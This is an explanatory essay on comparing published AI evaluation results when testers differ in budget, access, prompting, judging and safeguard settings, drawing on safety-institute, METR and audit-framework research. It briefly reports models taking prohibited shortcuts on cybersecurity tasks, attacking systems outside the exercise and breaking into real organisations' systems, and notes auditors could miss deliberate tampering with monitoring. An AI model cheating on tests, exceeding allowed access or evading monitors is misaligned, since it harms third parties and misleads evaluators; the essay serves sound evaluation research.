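# Comparing AI evaluation results when some evaluators test more thoroughly than others

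## Why a more thorough test can make a model look worse

Developers, governments and independent groups test AI models to learn what the models can do, how they behave and whether their protections against misuse work. They publish the results as percentages, counts and ratings, which readers use to compare one company's model with another's, or this year's model with last year's. But testers differ in time, money, access and skill, so a gap between two published figures may come from the models, the testing, or both.

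Differences in testing alone can produce a large gap between scores. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes this exercise, the network's first joint one. One of the tests was SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, some of which have no answer, so a model loses marks for making answers up. Singapore's team obtained an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 77.5 out of 100, while the UK team obtained 73.3 and the US team 82.7.

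The three teams prompted the model differently. Singapore's team showed it four worked examples, and the other two showed none. Singapore and the UK gave basic instructions and did not have the model reason in writing before it answered. The US team asked for written reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time tuning its prompts for this test. The UK and US institutes reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points on scores that were 9.4 points apart. These margins cover only chance variation within one way of testing, so a reader who relied on them would have confidently concluded that the two institutes had tested different models. Because the US team changed both the written reasoning and the instructions at once, no one can tell how much of the 9.4-point gap came from each.

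The setups were much closer on a second test, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams used eight worked examples with written reasoning, and Singapore and the US used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than five points. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the discrepancy to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write before being cut off. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2, compared with 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US.

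The institutes reconciled their GSM8K figures by correcting them. They could not do that with SQuAD 2.0, where no team had made a mistake, so they reported the spread of scores across the prompting strategies and documented the choices behind each. The right score of the three depends on the question. A score from basic instructions is closer to what a casual user would get, while one from tuned prompts is closer to the most the model can do. Statisticians call the quantity that a number is meant to estimate its estimand. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher with a medical background, likens the GSM8K episode to three laboratories disagreeing about the same blood sample, which would set off an investigation of every result from those assays. The comparison is fair for GSM8K but fits SQuAD 2.0 less well, since there the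 teams varied their prompts on purpose to see what would happen.

### What testers measure, and under what conditions

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An audit is a wider examination of a system or its developer that includes evaluations; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, covers outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. An audit regime is the full set of conditions under which auditors work: their access to the model, time, budget, number of attempts, staff, scoring and rules on publication. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form for auditors to record much of this. A regime's thoroughness is how likely it is to reveal a capability or flaw that exists.

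How thoroughly a model is tested often depends on practical limits. Outside researchers often share a single connection to an unreleased model with other testers, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and they reach its usage caps before they can run large evaluations in the time left before release. A single evaluator may also test some models more than others. In a comparison of models on a simulated cyberattack, the UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave several recent models an average of 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and 5 runs of up to 100 million (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The older GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 got 10 runs of up to 10 million tokens and no runs at the higher limit.

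The same network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes several kinds of evaluation in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Three matter most for comparing audits.

Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs tasks. The result depends on elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance. It also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, retries and instructions during the test, and on the token budget, the maximum amount of text the model may read and write on each task.

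Safeguard evaluations test whether a model's protections withstand attempts to get past them. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they obtained a forbidden response under a stated counting rule. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether a response counts. When people carry out the attacks, their skill is part of the testing regime. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) warns that such studies are hard to compare because testers differ in expertise and even in their mood on the day. It cites a study of planning for biological attacks in which differences in expertise explained more of the participants' success than access to a language model did.

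Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as flattering a user or breaking a rule, when nobody is forcing it to.

### What is there, and what the testing reveals

One relation governs the comparison of all such results:

reported = present × chance that this regime reveals it

A more thorough audit will usually find more flaws in the same model. Suppose a model has 40 flaws and a regime has, on average, a 25% chance of finding each one. Its auditors will report about 10 flaws on average, while those in a regime with a 75% chance will report about 30. Any single audit may find somewhat more or fewer. A regime's detection probability for a flaw is the chance that it finds the flaw if the flaw exists. Auditors can't observe this probability directly, so they have to estimate it, for example from how often separate teams find the same flaws.

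The same relation holds for percentages. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that some attack could get through, multiplied by the chance that these testers find such an attack. A capability score is the share of tasks within the model's reach, multiplied by the chance that a run succeeds and the scoring recognises the success. Whether a task is within reach is less clear-cut than whether a model has a flaw, because a model can do more tasks when testers allow it more resources. For this reason, AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that capability is a curve over computing effort, not a single score, and that a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound.

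The relation also leaves out false alarms: successes that the model did not earn, forbidden responses that were really refusals, flaws that were not flaws. These add to the reported figure without being present in the model. The fuller version is therefore

reported = present × chance of detection + false alarms

and with it one can work out which way extra thoroughness will push each kind of result.

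More testing effort usually makes a capability more likely to show up, so it raises capability scores. AISI tested one recent model on cybersecurity tasks with two token budgets and measured its 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. A reader who saw only the first figure could not have known whether the model was weak or the budget was too small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it above a threshold that matters to regulators or developers. More effort does not always raise scores, however. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every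 model that AISI ran stopped improving within its usual budget.

Attack success rates rise with testing effort when one forbidden response in any number of attempts counts as a success, because further attempts can add successes but never remove them.

A more thorough review also tends to find more flaws, which can make a model's record look worse. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 past runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. If each incident was confined to a separate run, a reviewer who checked a random tenth of the runs would have had about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of finding none and reporting a better record for the same models.

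Checking a model's results more closely is different from putting more effort into the test, and it can lower the model's capability score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI's study of how five leading models approached cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut or a prohibited action ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), though nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the exercise. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. The rates don't measure how much cheating inflated the models' scores, since a run that included a prohibited action may still have failed. But if testers credit a model with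 60 tasks out of 100 and the transcripts show that it cheated on 6 of those 60, an evaluator who reads the transcripts would lower the score to 54, while one who doesn't would publish 60.

In the GSM8K case, by contrast, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the institutes looked for the cause of a low result. Whether checking raises or lowers a score depends on which runs people check. Reading failed runs turns up correct answers that the software missed, while reading successful ones turns up cheating. A team that reads only its failed runs will therefore tend to revise its score upwards, so teams need to check for both problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read failed runs in particular, and it also recommends automated scanning of transcripts for cheating.

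Judges of harmful responses also make errors of this kind. The LessWrong researcher found that detecting refusals by keyword, a common shortcut, would have counted long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance, which would have created or reversed five of the study's findings. An audit with a more careful judge can therefore report a lower attack success rate than an audit with a careless judge and the same number of attempts.

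For propensities, the effect has no general direction. The same researcher tested five models on BBQ, a test of social bias, first with multiple-choice questions and then with the same questions in open form, and the share of safe answers rose from 83.0% to 99.2%. On a test of flattery, the same change raised the safe share from 33.7% to 53.3%. Lenient scoring of open answers does not easily explain these rises, because the switch to open questions lowered scores by 9.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and made almost no difference on a test of factual recall. The researcher built the testing software with the help of one of the models in the wider study, and says that the conclusions hold without that model. Neither format is more thorough than the other. The format seems to change the behaviour itself, or what the test counts as that behaviour, so multiplying by a chance of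 detection does not describe the effect well. Such effects also do not always shift every model equally. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) points to earlier research in which changing the format or wording of the prompts changed the ranking of models as well as their scores.

### Two invented audits

In this invented example, auditors test Model A lightly and Model B thoroughly. The numbers are made up, except for the two token budgets, which are the ones AISI compared.

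| Invented example | Model A, light audit | Model B, deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Token budget per task | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Attempts per harmful request | 10 | 100 |
| Teams | 1 | 2, working independently |
| Tasks solved | 30% | 45% |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 60% |
| Flaws found | 10 | 16 |

Model B had the more demanding audit in every respect, and more effort tends to raise all three results. The table would therefore look much like this if the models were identical, and it could look like this even if Model B were safer. Model B may be more capable and less safe than Model A, but the table doesn't establish this.

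Leaving false alarms aside, whether Model B has more flaws depends on how much more likely the deep audit was to find any given flaw. The deep audit found 1.6 times as many flaws as the light one. If it was exactly 1.6 times as likely to find any given flaw, the models have about the same number, and if it was twice as likely, Model B has fewer. The corresponding ratio is 1.5 for tasks solved and 3 for attack success. A ratio of 3 is harder to explain by differences in testing alone. If the safeguards were equally strong, the light audit broke through on at most a third of the requests that were open to attack, since the deep audit's chance of success can't exceed 100%.

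## Establishing what each evaluation did and what it measured

Before comparing two published results, a reader has to find out what each team did and decide whether the two numbers measure the same thing. The first task is mostly clerical work, in which the reader fills in a profile of each audit regime from the evaluators' report, any code or logs they released, and the developer's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The profile for the two invented audits is shown below.

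| Field | What to record | Light audit, Model A (invented) | Deep audit, Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, date and reasoning setting | Release version, highest setting | Release version, highest setting |
| Safeguards | On or off, for each test | Off for tasks, on for harmful requests | Off for tasks, on for harmful requests |
| Access | Outputs only, or also reasoning, internals and documents | Outputs only | Outputs and written reasoning |
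| Harness | Tools, memory, retries and instructions | Basic agent with a command line | Basic agent with a command line |
| Token budget | Limit per task | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Attempts | Number per request, and how they combine | 10, any success counts | 100, any success counts |
| Calendar time | Start to finish | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Staff | Number and expertise | 1 team, expertise unknown | 2 independent teams of specialists |
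| Scoring | Who or what judged, and how often it errs | A language model, error rate unknown | The same language model, error rate unknown |
| Scope | Tasks, requests and kinds of flaw | One shared set of tasks and requests; any flaw | The same |
| Publication | Who decided what to publish | Unknown | The auditors |

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to publish much of this information: the claim the test is meant to support, the tasks, the system and its settings, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. The list leaves out the testers' skill and who controlled publication, though both affect what readers see.

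A product name isn't enough to identify the model that was tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that providers have swapped in weaker or compressed versions at busy times without telling evaluators, and have updated models in the middle of a test. A company can also change the instructions, filters or tools around a model without changing the model itself. Scores also depend on the reasoning setting. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort and 55.1% at low effort.

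Calendar time is a poor guide to the amount of testing, because evaluators lose days to usage caps and to connection faults that appear only after hours of running. Most outside evaluators work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and which findings are published. If the developer could hold back findings, a report without bad results is weak evidence that the testers found none.

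When a field is missing, the reader should write "unknown" rather than assume the usual practice, then check how the comparison would turn out with each plausible value. If Model A would still look better with all of them, the missing information doesn't affect the ranking, but if any of them would reverse the order, the comparison depends on something nobody has disclosed.

### When neither regime is more thorough

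A profile can't be reduced to a single thoroughness score, because even access doesn't fit on one scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes three levels of access to the model, each of which includes the one before. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access adds all of the model's internals. The paper separately defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, internal documents and versions of the model without refusals. An auditor can have the internal documents but not the model's internals, or the reverse.

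Suppose, in another invented case, that one team has a week to read a model's written reasoning, while another has three months but sees only the model's outputs. The first team finds 80% of the ways the model deceives its users and 20% of the rare prompts that defeat its safeguards. The second team finds 20% of the deceptions and 80% of the prompts. If the model has 10 flaws of each kind, each team finds 10 flaws on average. If it has 15 forms of deception and 5 such prompts, the first team finds an average of 13 flaws and the second finds 7. Neither team is more thorough in general, so no single correction factor could convert one team's count into the other's.

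Without knowing the detection probabilities, a reader can rank two regimes only if one is at least as demanding as the other in every field. The invented deep audit is at least as demanding as the light audit wherever both entries are known, but the expertise of the light audit's team is unknown, and a very skilled team could make up for some of the missing time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Each level includes the access provided at the lower levels.

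| Level | Time | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of a model; some internal information about it | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the workings of key systems; sample logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Problems in parts that nobody sampled; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
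| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and visits at short notice, with several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in cryptography |

Auditors at AAL-1 take most of the company's statements at face value, while those at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, though a deeply suspicious party would still not risk much on it. An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if the company has large resources and is trying to cheat. The paper estimates that an audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels,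 but it describes these figures as very uncertain. When the paper appeared in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable, and its authors hoped that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year.

Two audits at the same level are not necessarily comparable. Both invented audits could qualify as AAL-1 if the deep auditors looked at a single system and relied on the company's account of everything else. Two weeks and three months both roughly fit the level's range. Yet the deep audit allowed 20 times as many tokens per task and 10 times as many attempts per request. The levels don't fix the token budget, the number of attempts, the harness or the judge. In the paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Another AAL-1 team with a larger budget might find such evidence in the same system, even if neither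 team made a mistake.

The paper also applies its access labels inconsistently, listing written reasoning under AAL-1, which it describes as black-box, but elsewhere giving it as an example of gray-box access. Audits at different levels can still contain a comparable result if both teams ran the same test with the same settings. An assurance level therefore helps a reader judge how far to trust the entries in a profile, particularly those from the developer, but it can't replace those entries.

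### What developers change and what they leave out

SWE-bench Verified shows how much evaluations with the same benchmark name can vary. The benchmark has 500 real problems from public software projects. The model edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem. OpenAI has since retired the benchmark after finding serious faults in it, but developers quoted it in their announcements for years. Developers used different procedures from one another, and often changed their own between releases. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes another variant, which the research group runs independently with 484 tasks and a harness it significantly upgraded in February 2026.

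| Whose results | Tasks | Trials averaged | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Unknown | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | No planning tool; reasoning apparently off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Reasoning on, maximum effort |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 | 4, where stated | Often unstated |
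| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and submit tool |

Some of these differences matter more than others. Averaging over more trials makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks on average, then with one trial per task, the standard error from the model's own randomness (the typical size of the chance error) is at most √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. This maximum falls to 0.8 points with 5 trials and 0.4 with 25. In practice the standard error is smaller, because models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

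Leaving out tasks changes the estimand, but by a limited amount. A model that scores 80% on 477 tasks would score 76.3% on all 500 if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 80.9% if it solved them, a range of 4.6 points. The five models in the summary table of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 score between 76.2% and 80.9%, so the missing tasks alone could account for nearly all of that 4.7-point spread.

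Changes in tools and reasoning are a bigger problem, because readers can't tell from the published figures how large their effect could be. The same table gives 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 80.9% for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 reasoned before it answered and Opus 4.5 apparently did not, so the similar scores may not mean the models are equally capable. Telling Opus 4.6 to use its tools more and write its own tests first raised its score from 80.84% to 81.4%, an increase several times the gap between the two models.

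The number of trials can also matter a great deal when testers combine them in some way other than averaging. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 responses for its o1 model and from 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it seems to have dropped voting and let the model use tools. The chance that a majority answer is right is a different quantity from the chance that a single answer is right, and repeating the measurements doesn't remove the difference.

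A patient reader can piece together the history of SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was famous and some of the system cards are detailed. Most results come with far less information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the few settings needed to rerun the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The limit on output length was missing for 95.6%, and the setting that controls the randomness of answers was missing for 93.9%. For tests in which a model uses tools over many steps, none of the results came with the evaluation plan or its limits.

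The wider documentation was just as sparse, and the median benchmark had information for only about three of the 28 fields in the researchers' scheme (10.7%). For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside party had reported, the outside parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Some of this gap may come from how the team collected the data, because the database draws on leaderboards, converted test logs and volunteers' contributions and may omit settings published in system cards. But even Anthropic's detailed card for Opus 4.6 gives "default" sampling settings without their values.

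There is rarely a second result to check against, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Among 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold used by Reuel and colleagues. They did not allow for chance, so some of the 94 disagreements may be noise, especially on small benchmarks.

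### Deciding whether two numbers have the same estimand

With a complete profile, readers can work out what each number estimates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain how to do this for attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and much of their reasoning applies to other results too. They first separate three kinds of claim that people conflate when they quote two rates. Suppose one attack method succeeded on 65% of harmful requests and another on 40%. Saying that the first method did better in those trials is a description. Saying that it would do better on other requests of the same kind is an inference. Calling it the superior method, or calling a model safer because attacks on it fail more often, is an evaluation, which depends on whether the success rate is a sensible proxy for superiority or safety. A statistical significance test helps only with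 the inference, and only with the part that concerns chance.

Under their framework, evaluators define the estimand through a threat model with three parts: the success criteria, which define exactly what counts as a forbidden response; the population of harmful requests that matters; and the conditions, which cover the attackers' methods, resources and information. Evaluators also need a rule for combining several attempts at one request. The estimand is the probability that attackers working under those conditions obtain a response that meets the criteria, for a request drawn at random from that population. Testers cannot observe this probability directly, so they estimate it using a finite list of requests in place of the population and a fallible judge in place of the success criteria.

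A reader can meaningfully compare two attack success rates if they meet two conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call one of these conditions conceptual coherence. It holds when comparing the true probabilities, if they were known, would support the reader's claim. As a medical analogy, they describe a researcher who compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison fairer. The same mistake occurred in an AI study they examined, where one attack got credit for the best of 392 responses while its rival had only one response.

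The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate accurately estimates the quantity it is meant to estimate. The choice of requests can undermine it. A widely cited study used 160 "harmful" requests, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not in two. A high success rate on that list is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe. Validity also suffers if the judge errs more often on one model's answers than on another's.

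Capability scores have the same problems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, studied whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified is usable. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code and would have rejected many that had passed the automated tests. The benchmark score is a reasonable estimate of how often a model's code passes those tests, but a poor estimate of how often a maintainer would accept it. Because the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical and covered only three projects, METR's result is better used as a warning about the scores than as a way to convert them into acceptance rates. It also doesn't show whether the mismatch is equal for all models, which readers would need to know to compare them.

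A change in scoring can change a result just as much. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had used shortcuts in some of its successes, and without those successes the estimate was about 6 hours. A reader who compared the 13-hour figure with another model's already corrected figure would be comparing two different quantities.

Requiring a perfect match on both conditions would be too strict, because hardly any two regimes match in every field and readers would have to reject most published comparisons. Even when evaluators published different quantities, they can sometimes calculate the same one for both models from the records of the runs. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this is often impossible unless testers have kept very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments because existing logs were not enough. Their argument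 does not apply to the many red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, that aim only to show that a failure can happen, since one good example is enough for that.

### Matching the setup to the claim

OpenAI's playbook addresses the same problem by starting from the claim an evaluator wants to make. It distinguishes three claims, each of which needs its own setup.

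A strong-elicitation claim is that a system can do a kind of task when testers draw out its best credible performance. To support it, testers need to give the system the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, they should report that.

In a controlled comparison, evaluators test whether one system outperforms another under the same conditions. They keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness for all systems or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR's time horizons are an example. When METR enlarged its task set and changed its testing software, it disclosed the changes and retested models under the new setup. The developers who changed their SWE-bench procedures mostly did not do this.

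A claim of safeguard robustness is that a system's protections will hold against a certain kind of attacker. To support it, evaluators need to test the system with the strongest attack that such an attacker could credibly mount within a stated budget. Testing with simple prompts would support only a narrower claim, and testing with a larger budget than the attacker could ever have would exaggerate the danger.

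Readers can be misled when they compare a score from a strong-elicitation test with one from a controlled comparison. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a general-purpose harness called Terminus-2 and got 65.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in the same harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI. Claude therefore led by 7.9 points when both models used Terminus-2, and by 0.7 points when GPT-5.2-Codex used Codex CLI and Claude stayed in Terminus-2. Only the larger gap comes from a controlled comparison. The smaller one doesn't quite compare the two systems at their best either, because Terminus-2 clearly didn't suit GPT-5.2-Codex and may not have suited Claude. The summary table in Anthropic's system card shows the scores behind the smaller gap, 65.4% and 64.7%, side by side.

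OpenAI suggests that a shared harness, such as Codex CLI, could give all systems the same tools, but a harness built by one company may favour that company's models. Using the same harness for every model removes one difference between the evaluation regimes, but the harness can still fit some models better than others. OpenAI concedes that a standard harness can understate a model's capability. The playbook says nothing definite about propensity evaluations, which it sets aside as needing more work.

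### Results before and after safeguards

The same model can also score differently with its safeguards on and off. Testers who want to know what a model could do if misused need a version that doesn't refuse. With safeguards on, a capability score reflects both what the model can do and how often it refuses. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses a third of them, regardless of difficulty. It will score 40% and look weaker than a model that can solve only 45% but never refuses. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report whether refusals affected a capability result and, if so, in how many runs.

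In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should publish results both with and without safety measures, and found that most published only one. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had tested versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models that refused less often, but had not reported how well the finished safeguards worked. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Anyone comparing Anthropic's figures with Google's would therefore have been comparing one model's dangerous abilities with another's behaviour under safeguards.

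To show what each measure adds, the researchers tested four models then in use. They first asked questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were mild enough not to set off the models' filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
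| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 looks similar to GPT-4o if we compare only knowledge, and much like Gemini 1.5 Pro if we compare only compliance. But o1 knew much more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and would be more dangerous if someone got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a safety assessment. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute, and answering such questions falls well short of making a weapon. They tested realistic requests and didn't search for the strongest attack, so the compliance rates don't establish robustness in OpenAI's sense either.

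### Placing a pair of results

With the profiles filled in and the estimands settled, a pair of results falls into one of four groups.

| Verdict | When it applies | What a reader can claim | Invented audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable as they stand | Same estimand, valid measurement on both sides, and differences that affect only precision | The difference, with its margin of error | None |
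| Comparable after adjustment | Different estimands, but logs or a new test can yield the same quantity for both models | The adjusted difference | Tasks solved and attack success rate, if the auditors kept detailed logs |
| Only bounds possible | No way to calculate a common quantity, but known limits on how far a result could move | A range for each model, and an order only if the ranges don't overlap | Flaws found |
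| Not comparable | The numbers measure different things, or an unknown field could reverse the order and nothing limits its effect | Nothing about which model ranks higher | Overall safety |

In the invented example, the auditors gave both models the same tasks with the same harness, so the token budget is the main obstacle to comparing 30% with 45%. If the deep auditors logged how many tokens Model B had used by the time it solved each task, they can count the tasks it solved within 2.5 million tokens and compare that share with Model A's 30%. Without the logs, they know only that the share is between zero and 45%, so they can't tell which model is ahead, and the pair moves down to the third row.

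To compare the attack success rates, the auditors similarly need the results of Model B's first 10 attempts at each request. They should also have people recheck a sample of the judge's decisions for each model, because the judge's error rate is unknown and may be higher for one model than for the other.

The counts of flaws are harder to correct. If all the reported flaws are genuine, the 10 and the 16 are lower limits, and neither audit published an upper limit. The deep audit's two teams can compare their lists to estimate how many flaws both missed, but this isn't possible for the light audit, which had only one team.

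Neither audit defined overall safety, so the question of which model is safer doesn't specify a quantity to estimate, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. A reader can instead ask a narrower question, such as which model better resists an attacker who makes 10 attempts, and may be able to answer it from the deep audit's logs.

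## Comparing capability scores obtained with different budgets and setups

A capability score is one point on a curve of success rate against token budget. To draw the curve, testers record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The curve's height at 5 million tokens is the share of all runs that had succeeded by then. The curve never falls, because a success at 2 million tokens still counts at 5 million. Two models' curves can cross, so a model that leads at a small budget may trail at a large one.

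McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves at AISI for 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran six of the models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI data from ten models on a suite of 71 hacking tasks and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network.

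Each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions. In the first, the harness reported whether each answer was right and ended the run once one was. In the second, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. All the cybersecurity runs used the first kind of feedback. In both conditions, the model could submit up to 999 answers. When the record of its work grew too long, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary the model wrote, a technique called compaction.

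The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest that other evaluators typically use to the much larger one in the study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
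| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench, hard questions (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on Terminal-Bench barely rose, but its token budget grew by only 37%. For the same proportional increase in tokens, its scores rose nearly as fast as those on FrontierMath. AISI's summary of the research starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Reports of the gain from a larger budget therefore need to state both the starting and ending budgets.

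The averages are also a poor basis for correcting another model's score. McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the spread is almost as large as the gain. Their FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data.

The researchers treated a curve as flat if it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens when the budget ran out. On HealthBench, all six models' curves flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still rising at 10 million tokens, and on the 71 hacking tasks, all ten were still rising at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of six flattened between the usual budget and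 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

A flat curve shows only that more of the same kind of effort didn't help. Splitting HealthBench's total budget across ten separate runs and counting the best one raised the pass rate from 50% to 78%. The same change raised Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did slightly worse on FrontierMath with a split budget. So two audits that use the same number of tokens can still measure different things.

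Telling the model whether each answer was right also changed the results on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro and not statistically significant on the other three. Such feedback is realistic for code, which a programmer can run, but less so for an open question whose answer nobody knows. Even without feedback, the study credited a run if any of its answers was correct, whereas a user would have to pick one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

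### Successes that come late

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a skilled person roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure on that task for every model.

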